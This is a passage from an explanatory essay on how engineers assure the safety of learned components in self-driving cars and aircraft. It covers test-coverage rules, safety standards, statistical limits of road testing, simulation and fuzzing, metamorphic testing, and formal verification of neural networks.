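Two tests are enough to run this line of code and produce both possible answers. The car should brake with TTT and shouldn't with FFF. But if a programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the code would still pass both tests, and the car would ignore any obstacle that only one sensor detected.

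Aviation therefore has a stricter rule for its most critical software, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this here:

| Test (A, B, C) | Correct result | Result if the programmer typed "and" for "or" |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | Brake | Don't brake |
| FFT | Don't brake | Don't brake |
| FTT | Brake | Don't brake |
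| TFF | Don't brake | Don't brake |

TFT and FFT differ only in A, and the correct result changes between them, so A affects the result by itself. The pair FFT and FTT shows the same for B, and the pair TFT and TFF shows it for C. The programmer's mistake gives the wrong answer in two of the four tests.

Testing every combination of three true-or-false conditions would take eight tests, which is manageable. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, whereas modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can need as few as 11. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination is impractical. MC/DC is still a lot of work, and Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation developers called it difficult and its cost exorbitant.

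Even full test coverage can't reveal code that somebody forgot to write. The planner that failed to subtract 3 metres from the distance to the van could still pass a coverage check, because the check only measures whether the tests ran the code that exists.

### Why coverage tells so little about a neural network

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. A unit that combines the camera and lidar reports could calculate

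output = max(0, A + B + w),

where A and B are 1 for true and 0 for false, and w is a weight set by training. The car brakes if the output is above zero.

If training sets w to −0.5, the output is above zero when either sensor reports an obstacle, so the unit has learned "or". If training sets w to −1.5, the same code gives an output above zero only when both sensors report one, so the unit has learned "and".

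Two tests, one with both sensors reporting an obstacle and one with neither, run all the code and make its only decision (whether the sum is above zero) come out both ways. Since that decision has a single condition, the tests also satisfy MC/DC, the strictest coverage rule. Both versions of the unit pass. MC/DC would have forced the team to run a test that exposed the wrong "and" in conventional code, but in the network the same mistake is in a number, and MC/DC doesn't require any test that would find it.

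A pedestrian detector may have millions of weights, but the code that uses them mostly repeats the same few operations, so processing one photograph can execute nearly all of it. Replacing every weight with a random number would make the detector useless, but the code coverage report would look just as good. Measuring coverage is still worthwhile for the conventional code around the model, where many of the known bugs are.

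### Where the method breaks

The first difficulty is the lack of a specification, which TR 5469 lists as a basic problem in verifying AI. For example, it is hard to write down what a pedestrian detector must detect. Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users, while "any person outside a vehicle" includes someone on a balcony. A life-sized photograph on the side of a bus isn't a person, but it can look like one in a camera image. The specification also has to state how much of a child behind a parked car must be visible before the detector should respond.

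Even a perfect definition of a pedestrian in words wouldn't tell a programmer which patterns of pixels to look for. Developers can instead specify performance, for example that the detector must find 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight. But a detector can meet that overall target and still keep missing a particular group, like the wheelchair users in the earlier example.

Machine learning also breaks traceability. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US aviation regulators, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE explained that engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but can't directly trace the detailed design that a machine produces in training. An engineer who wants to see how a detector meets the requirement to find wheelchair users has no particular weights to inspect, because many of the weights involved also help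 to detect everyone else.

The loss also matters when tracing code back to requirements. A reviewer who found a line of code that turned stop signs into speed-limit signs whenever a sticker was present would ask which requirement it met. A backdoor in a trained model can cause the same behavior, but there is no such line for a reviewer to find.

The training data takes over much of the role of the requirements, which is how the early Covid-19 systems learned to distinguish adults from children. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, holds that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. The data therefore needs review, but a team that can read 500 written requirements in a week can't look through five million photographs. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because a fleet of cars mostly records ordinary driving, and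 TR 5469 warns that adding many common examples can steer a model away from rare but real cases.

Finally, retraining makes it harder to decide what to retest after a change. When engineers edit conventional code, they work out which other parts the edit could affect and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining can change any of a model's responses, so they have no obvious tests to skip. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that adapting a general model to a new task also makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete, so a carmaker that adapts a supplier's model can't rely on the supplier's safety evidence.

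A model that keeps learning on the road would be worse still, because it would drift away from the version the engineers tested. Ullrich and colleagues prefer to retrain the model away from the road at regular intervals and then check the system again, much as Germany requires periodic car inspections.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a car can also hurt someone when every part works as built. A camera facing a low sun may not detect a cyclist. The camera isn't broken and the code has no bug, but the design isn't good enough for that situation.

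ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them, including foreseeable misuse by the driver. They then improve the design or restrict the operational design domain. To handle low sun, they might add a radar or make the car slow down when the camera is dazzled.

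The standard distinguishes dangerous situations the developers know about from those they haven't yet discovered. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix was an undiscovered danger until two Waymo cars hit it. Engineers can work through a list of known dangers, but they can only search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk, which is partly a statistical problem.

SOTIF suits machine learning better than the older standards because it doesn't depend on finding a defect in the code. It has an annex on machine learning, but gives too little detail on how to choose training data or when to trust a retrained model. Ullrich and colleagues agree with an earlier analysis that neither conventional functional safety nor SOTIF deals adequately with AI in cars.

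### New standards for industry

According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report therefore gives engineers a way to classify each use of AI by how much the safety function depends on it.

In the earlier reactor example, a model that decides by itself when to shut the reactor down would be at A1, the most demanding level. A model that only chooses the temperature, backed by a separate shutdown device, would probably be at level C, because its bad choices affect how often that device has to act. A model that can't influence the safety function would be at level D.

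Engineers also classify the technology by whether existing standards can cover it. Where they can't, the team's main task under TR 5469 is to identify the properties the AI needs for safety and set acceptance criteria for each stage of building and running it. But TR 5469 is guidance and isn't mandatory, as the certification company Nemko explains.

A successor series, TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. The first part will contain them, for use alongside the existing standards, and the other two will contain guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance, AI specialists and functional-safety specialists are writing the series together, and the guidance will cover how security threats can affect safety. The series isn't finished, and the part with the examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

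### New standards for cars

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, has covered AI in series-production vehicles since December 2024. Its central requirement is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the AI doesn't create unreasonable risk. It covers both malfunctions and outputs that aren't good enough, so a team can start work without first deciding whether failing to detect a pedestrian counts as a bug.

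The contents list in ISO's preview of ISO/PAS 8800 shows that it adapts much of the conventional method. Datasets get requirements, a design, verification, validation and maintenance, just as software does. A retrained model goes through validation and approval again before it returns to cars. ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, and ISO has already marked it for revision.

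The survey by Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in their attention to data and their coverage of an AI system's whole life cycle. The journal published the survey in November 2024 (it is often dated to 2025, when a free version appeared online), while ISO/PAS 8800 was still a draft. The published version of ISO/PAS 8800 addresses much of this criticism, with a long chapter on datasets and another on monitoring and retraining after release.

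The specification doesn't resolve the whole problem. A "publicly available specification" is quicker to produce than a full international standard, and more provisional. Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 relevant standards in development, but they couldn't read the drafts and had to judge many of them by their titles. A carmaker trying to comply may have trouble working out which standards apply.

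### New standards for aircraft

Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, and its main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is still a draft. An early ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft presented in August 2025 treats the model, its data processing and the hardware or software that runs them as a single unit. Engineers still do the usual hazard analysis and set requirements for the unit's performance and data quality, but they don't trace requirements to individual weights. The model must learn from labelled examples before deployment and can't keep learning in flight.

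The committee also excluded the most dangerous uses. The draft applies only up to level C, which covers failures that might overload the crew or injure people but not failures that could destroy the aircraft. It also leaves out cybersecurity, which is a serious gap until EUROCAE finishes its separate report on the subject.

EASA is writing the European rules. It mainly demands evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating conditions, including evidence that the training data is suitable. It also wants the human role to be workable and warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough.

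EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency still had to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper on more advanced systems, including some that could operate with nobody present.

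### New rules, or the old ones properly applied?

Most people who write aviation standards think machine learning needs new rules. The first report from an SAE International committee, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, set out to explain why the existing standards can't be relied on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) gives the usual reason, that data now drives development where requirements used to. A document in a consultation by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, calls the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

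Kroll and colleagues argue instead that developers wrongly assumed machine learning was a completely new kind of engineering, and that this led to "widespread abandonment of traditional requirements engineering". Programmers' tools automatically record every change, which should make software easier to trace than a bridge, but the reasons for a change usually end up in scattered notes, if anyone writes them down. Kroll and colleagues also object to treating a model's test scores as evidence of safety, because accidents often come from interactions between parts that each work as intended.

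The case for new rules is strong for the weights, because even a careful engineer cannot point to the ones that detect wheelchair users. But the team can still write down that the car must detect them, decide how many pictures of them the training data needs at night and in rain, and test the detector on separate pictures. If the detector later misses someone in a wheelchair, investigators can check whether the team forgot the requirement, collected too few pictures or ignored a bad test result. This makes the team's decisions traceable, which is mostly what Kroll and colleagues want, and it requires only a modest extension of the conventional method.

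Preventing many of the failures in service didn't require new theory. Uber's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which an ordinary hazard analysis should have caught. Volvo's truck stopped checking for the edge of a ramp when it went slightly too fast, and a reviewer could have questioned that rule without knowing anything about neural networks. In such cases the old rules would probably have helped more than new ones, if people had followed them. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety paperwork can turn into a ritual, and requiring more documents could easily make that worse.

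Aviation has traditionally been stricter than the car industry, and its draft standard keeps learned components out of functions whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Driverless cars already use learned components to detect people in the road, where a failure can kill. Carmakers can reduce their dependence on any one model by adding other sensors and independent checks, but they can't follow aviation in limiting AI to less critical functions, because they need it to detect people.

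## How much can testing show?

A carmaker that can't trace a pedestrian detector's behaviour to particular weights can still test the detector, or drive the whole car for a long time and count the failures. This works well for frequent failures, but it takes an enormous amount of testing for the rare failures that kill people.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. A trial might be a mile of driving or an hour of flight. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

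Testers who have seen no failures in n trials may want to claim that the failure rate is below p. They could be wrong, because a worse system sometimes gets through by luck. They therefore choose a small probability a, such as 5%, and require that a system with a failure rate of p would have had at most that chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

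n ≥ −ln(a)/p.

The testers' confidence is 1 − a. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so they need about 3/p trials without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

A common requirement for the most critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. The requirement is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.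 Each aircraft has many such systems.

Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

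Testers normally fix the bugs they find, which makes failures rarer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this improvement using data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, which leaves the ones that are hardest to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

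Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule of thumb. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure is therefore very little evidence that the program will run without failure for the next billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They complained that aviation still demanded failure rates that nobody could demonstrate, then certified software by "some other, insufficient method". That method is the careful development process described in the previous section. The safety record of airliners suggests that it works better than the complaint implies, but that record was not available when the software was certified. Littlewood and Strigini also found that users of the industrial standard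 IEC 61508 did not agree on how reliable a system is if its developers have followed the practices for a given integrity level.

The limits of testing are not the same for every system. An emergency shutdown device for a reactor may have to act only once in several years, and testers can simulate thousands of emergencies in a day. To show that it fails in fewer than one emergency in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible if each test is quick and realistic.

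### How far do cars have to drive?

The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND. The calculation starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

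Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million in early July.

That doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The 275 million miles must include no deaths, even in crashes that another driver caused, because the human figure counts those deaths too. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The national average is also a poor benchmark for a taxi service in a few cities. It includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Kalra and Paddock point out that excluding them would lower the human rate and increase the miles needed.

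Injuries and ordinary crashes are much easier to measure. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a lower rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's rate amounts to roughly five crashes a week, so a large change would show up within a month or two.

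Strigini (2025) argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock, in their RAND calculation, were asking whether a company could show that its cars were safe enough *before* it put them on the road in large numbers. Strigini was replying to the criticism that the calculation was misleading. The software researcher Derek Jones had called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. But a record from a fleet that large would come too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

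Strigini's argument is the stronger one. At the human death rate, 275 million miles of driving produce three deaths on average, which is where the three in the rule comes from. A company that wants to prove by driving alone that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers has to expose the public to that risk during the test.

### When old miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble the trials. Waymo's miles come only from urban roads that it has mapped in advance, as analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) have noted, so they provide little evidence of how its cars would perform on country lanes. Even within one city, a car that has driven only in summer may fail in snow.

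It also assumes that trials are independent. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, but consecutive decisions concern almost the same scene, so if the car handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next one too. The hour therefore contains far fewer than 36,000 independent trials. Similarly, driving past the same 100 junctions a thousand times is less informative than driving past 100,000 different ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a cautious way to claim reliability when tests may be related like this.

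Testers also need to know what kind of failures they have counted. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by allowing a crash. If the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious. It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor failed at all. If it brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to work out what the car would have done otherwise.

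The biggest problem is the assumption that the software stays the same. Waymo drove its 271 million miles on many software releases. If a new release is in service for nine weeks at 4 million miles a week, it drives 36 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would only show that the death rate is below about 8 per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the human rate. One release would have to stay in service for more than a year to reach 275 million miles.

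Discarding all the earlier miles after each update seems too strict, because most of the software may not have changed. But an update can make a car worse without anybody noticing, as the school-bus release did. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that reusing evidence from earlier versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

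### Carrying evidence forward

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a belief about how reliable the system is, called a prior, and updates it with evidence. An optimistic prior produces an optimistic estimate. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by requiring only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then calculates the most pessimistic estimate that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

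*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this to a car that has driven in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor has to support a much weaker claim, that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000.

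After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter scenarios add less and less, because they can't settle whether summer is worse.

An assessor with no prior belief would need about 2,300 clean summer scenarios for 90% confidence. Most of the confidence in the example therefore comes from the assessor's prior belief of 80%, and the method's reliability depends on how good the reasons for that figure are.

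Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier methods for vehicles that have changed, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. This assumption is much harder to justify for a software update than for a change in the weather. Developers nearly always believe that their new release is better, but they are sometimes wrong. Anyone can check that a city has less rain and darkness in summer, but no similar measurement shows whether a retrained network has improved.

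A team can get some evidence by replaying recorded drives through the new software and examining every place where it behaves differently. This might have revealed the school-bus fault if the recordings included enough stopped buses.

The company can also release an update to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe driving by a small fleet justifies the next, larger stage. This limits the harm from a bad release, but a rare fault can take a long time to appear in a small fleet. In the earlier invented example, a fleet met 200 stopped school buses a week and passed 20 of them. If only 1% of the cars had the faulty release, they would pass one bus every five weeks on average.

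### Choosing better tests

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can learn more by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the self-driving car crashes in one of every 1,000 such cases. Testers would see one crash every 10 million miles on the road, but one every 1,000 runs in a simulator that produces only dangerous cut-ins. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a crash would support the claim that the software handles at least 99.9% of dangerous cut-ins.

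To apply this result to real roads, the team also has to know how often such cut-ins happen there. The result covers only situations that someone thought to simulate, which might not include a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

Self-driving companies rely heavily on simulation. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 15 billion simulated miles at Waymo, and 2.27 million simulated left turns across oncoming traffic that Aurora ran before trying one on a real road. People can't investigate every failure from so many runs by hand, so Wan and colleagues built a tool that replaces one component's output with the correct answer from the simulator and reruns the scenario. If the crash no longer happens, that output caused it. The tool correctly narrowed the search to a single message in more than 98%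 of cases, within 20 minutes.

A computer can also look for dangerous scenarios by itself. Fuzzing originally meant feeding a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashed. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, adapted the idea to whole driving systems with a tool called DriveFuzz. It works in a loop:

1. DriveFuzz starts with a map and a route, then adds or changes vehicles, pedestrians, weather and slippery patches.
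2. The driving software drives the route in CARLA, an open-source simulator.
3. DriveFuzz checks for collisions, traffic violations and cars that get stuck.
4. If it finds none, it scores how badly the car drove, for example by how hard it accelerated, and uses the score to choose changes that should make the driving worse.

The score makes this much more efficient than trying scenarios at random, because a near miss is a good place to look for a crash. DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Of the new bugs, 17 were in Autoware, 13 in CARLA's own driving program and three in the simulator itself. The developers had confirmed ten when the study appeared. The result is old, and the count doesn't show how many bugs remained. A search that deliberately makes situations worse also can't provide a failure rate, because its scenarios aren't a fair sample of ordinary driving.

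### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester who feeds a detector a million unlabelled street photographs doesn't know what it should find in them. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. If T is a change that shouldn't matter, such as making a picture slightly darker, the detector f should satisfy

f(T(x)) ≈ f(x).

If a system detects a pedestrian in an image but not in a slightly darker copy of it, at least one of the two results is wrong, even if nobody has checked whether a pedestrian was there.

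A test can also require the outputs to differ by a known amount. In the example of the car approaching a stationary van at 20 metres a second, the planner didn't correct for old data. Without knowing the true distance to the van, a tester could keep the reported position the same, make its timestamp 150 milliseconds older and check that the calculated gap shrinks by 3 metres. The faulty planner would return the same gap both times.

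Metamorphic tests have found serious problems in real driving software. In 2019, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun reported in *Communications of the ACM* that adding random lidar points outside the area Apollo was supposed to examine could make it miss obstacles inside that area. Similarly, comparing a model's outputs before and after compilation can expose silent bugs in a compiler like PyTorch's.

These tests miss consistent mistakes. A detector that never recognizes wheelchair users passes the darkness test because it misses them in both pictures. Testers also have to choose relations that are true. Mirroring a street scene, for example, may not simply reverse the correct steering, because it also puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road.

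### Does the simulator match the road?

Tang and colleagues identify the gap between simulated and real driving as one of the main issues in testing these systems. A simulator can misrepresent images, sensor noise, tyre grip or the behaviour of other drivers. When a test replays a recorded drive, the other cars keep following their recorded paths even if the car under test does something new. Engineers can model how those drivers would have reacted, but the result then depends on the model.

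The most dangerous simulator errors make the car look safer than it is. For example, a simulator that delivers every detection to the planner instantly would hide the missing 3-metre correction, however many miles the team simulated. Some other errors only waste time. If a car crashes in simulation because the simulated road is unrealistically slippery, engineers can investigate and dismiss the result.

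Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, so the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the program that judged the results could be trusted. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that their car has a serious fault in heavy rain that the simulator can't reproduce. After a billion simulated miles without a failure, they still can't be more than 95% confident that the car is free of serious faults, because the fault would not have changed the results.

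Developers can check a simulator by running the same scenarios on a test track and comparing the results. A company with a large fleet can also check whether the simulator predicts the right number of common events, such as hard braking. But accurate predictions of hard braking don't guarantee accurate predictions of fatal crashes, which are too rare to check directly. Simulator results are therefore more trustworthy for finding faults than for showing that none are left.

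### Attackers don't choose at random

All the failure rates in this section depend on how often each input occurs. Littlewood and Strigini required test inputs to be statistically representative of real use, but an attacker chooses inputs that rarely occur by chance.

Suppose a program fails only when a four-byte field in a message contains one particular value. The field has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a billion random tests have only a 21% chance of finding the flaw. The program's failure rate on random inputs is very low, but an attacker who finds the value by reading the code can make the program fail every time. The same applies to a backdoor in a model, whose trigger may never appear in millions of miles of ordinary driving.

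Fuzzing is a better test of security than random sampling because it searches for weaknesses, as an attacker would. Kim and colleagues argue that an attacker could exploit the bugs they found without hacking the car or faking any sensor signals, for example by moving a nearby vehicle in the right way. But when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, engineers can't use the rule of three to calculate a limit on the risk from its clean runs. An attacker may search for longer, use a better tool, or know something about the system that the testers didn't. To completely rule out an input that an attacker could exploit, engineers would have to prove that none exists.

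## Can a learned component be proved safe?

Testing covers only a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them, including the one value in four billion that an attacker is looking for. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a precise description of a system's behavior meets its specification for every allowed input. Engineers can already do this for small pieces of conventional code, though it takes a lot of work. Tools can also prove some useful properties of neural networks. But the most important property in a car is that it recognizes pedestrians, and nobody knows how to write that down in a form that a tool could check.

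### What a proof of conventional code covers

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. It has full control of the hardware and keeps the other programs apart, so a single fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what it must do, a detailed design, and the C code itself. They then proved, with a computer checking every step, that each level does only what the level above allows. If certain assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation.

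Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports that its proof is 200,000 lines long for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including the development of new tools.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions. The hardware has to work as described. About 340 lines of low-level code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of startup code also have to be correct, since they have been reviewed by people but aren't covered by the proof. Some devices can write directly to memory, and they must not overwrite the kernel. The proof also doesn't rule out leaks of secret data through the timing of operations. The original proof relied on the compiler being correct too, but for some processors the seL4 group can now check the compiler's output automatically.

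Checking this short list of assumptions is much easier than checking thousands of lines of code. The seL4 project considers the assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a tiny neural network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and calculates a braking force:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

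Each "max" is one unit of the network. It passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The specification is that y must never be negative. A million random tests would find no negative value, but that wouldn't prove there isn't one.

The least computationally demanding way to attempt a proof is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output is too. The difference x₁ − x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

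This leaves the question open. For y to be −1, the first unit would have to output 0, which requires x₁ = 0, and the second would have to output 1, which requires x₁ = 1. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it does not account for both units having the same inputs.

It helps to carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line in place of the second unit gives

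y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −½.

The limit is tighter but still below zero. The last step is to split the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
- If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ + x₂.

The inputs are never negative, so y can't be negative in either case, which completes the proof.

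Verification tools do the same thing on a larger scale. Carrying ranges or straight-line limits through the layers is called bound propagation, and splitting into cases is called branching. A typical tool calculates bounds first, splits the problem only where they are too loose, and repeats this for each part. It also searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that violates the specification, because finding one proves that the specification does not hold.

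Branching makes verification slow. In the example, the first unit needed no split because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. A unit creates new cases only if it can switch between zero and a positive output, but each such unit can double the number of cases. Ten of them can create 1,024 cases, and 300 can create about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check one by one. Good bounds usually let a tool rule out whole groups of cases at once. But, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes, the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every such problem.

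### What the tools can prove now

Early work concentrated on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties to check. One is that a network must never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks originally took days, and some never finished.

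Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure gives engineers a specific input to investigate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the network is dangerous, because the property may be too strict.

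The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The turning advice follows a safety rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predicted settings stay close to the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
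| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% is inflated by a single group of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, which made up nearly a third of the problems and which the tool solved completely. The problems also aren't a fair sample of real networks, because some researchers deliberately removed easy ones from the groups they submitted. The selection of groups changes from year to year, so a higher or lower total in another year wouldn't show how much the tools had improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and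 colleagues (2025), reports only 16 groups in the main track.

The results for VGG16 show that the difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so most units, like the first unit in the worked example, cannot switch. If every pixel can change, many more units can switch, even in a much smaller network.

The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for road safety. No tool proved for any sign that small pixel changes couldn't alter the network's reading of it, and α,β-CROWN found a change that did so in 36 of the 45 problems. The networks were simplified for low-power computers, so a carmaker's sign reader may be more robust.

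Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate, as adversarial training does. One network in the competition, trained to withstand fairly large pixel changes, classified only 57% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A verifier could prove the correct answer robust for 35% of the photographs. Ordinary training easily produces networks that classify more than 90% of them correctly, so a carmaker would have to give up a lot of accuracy for this guarantee.

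### Verifiers have bugs too

A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true, but verifiers are software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and Agate, the least accurate tool, had 955. Agate's developer blamed this partly on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous than invalid counterexamples, which mostly waste engineers' time, because a false proof could lead a manufacturer to install an unsafe network in a car.

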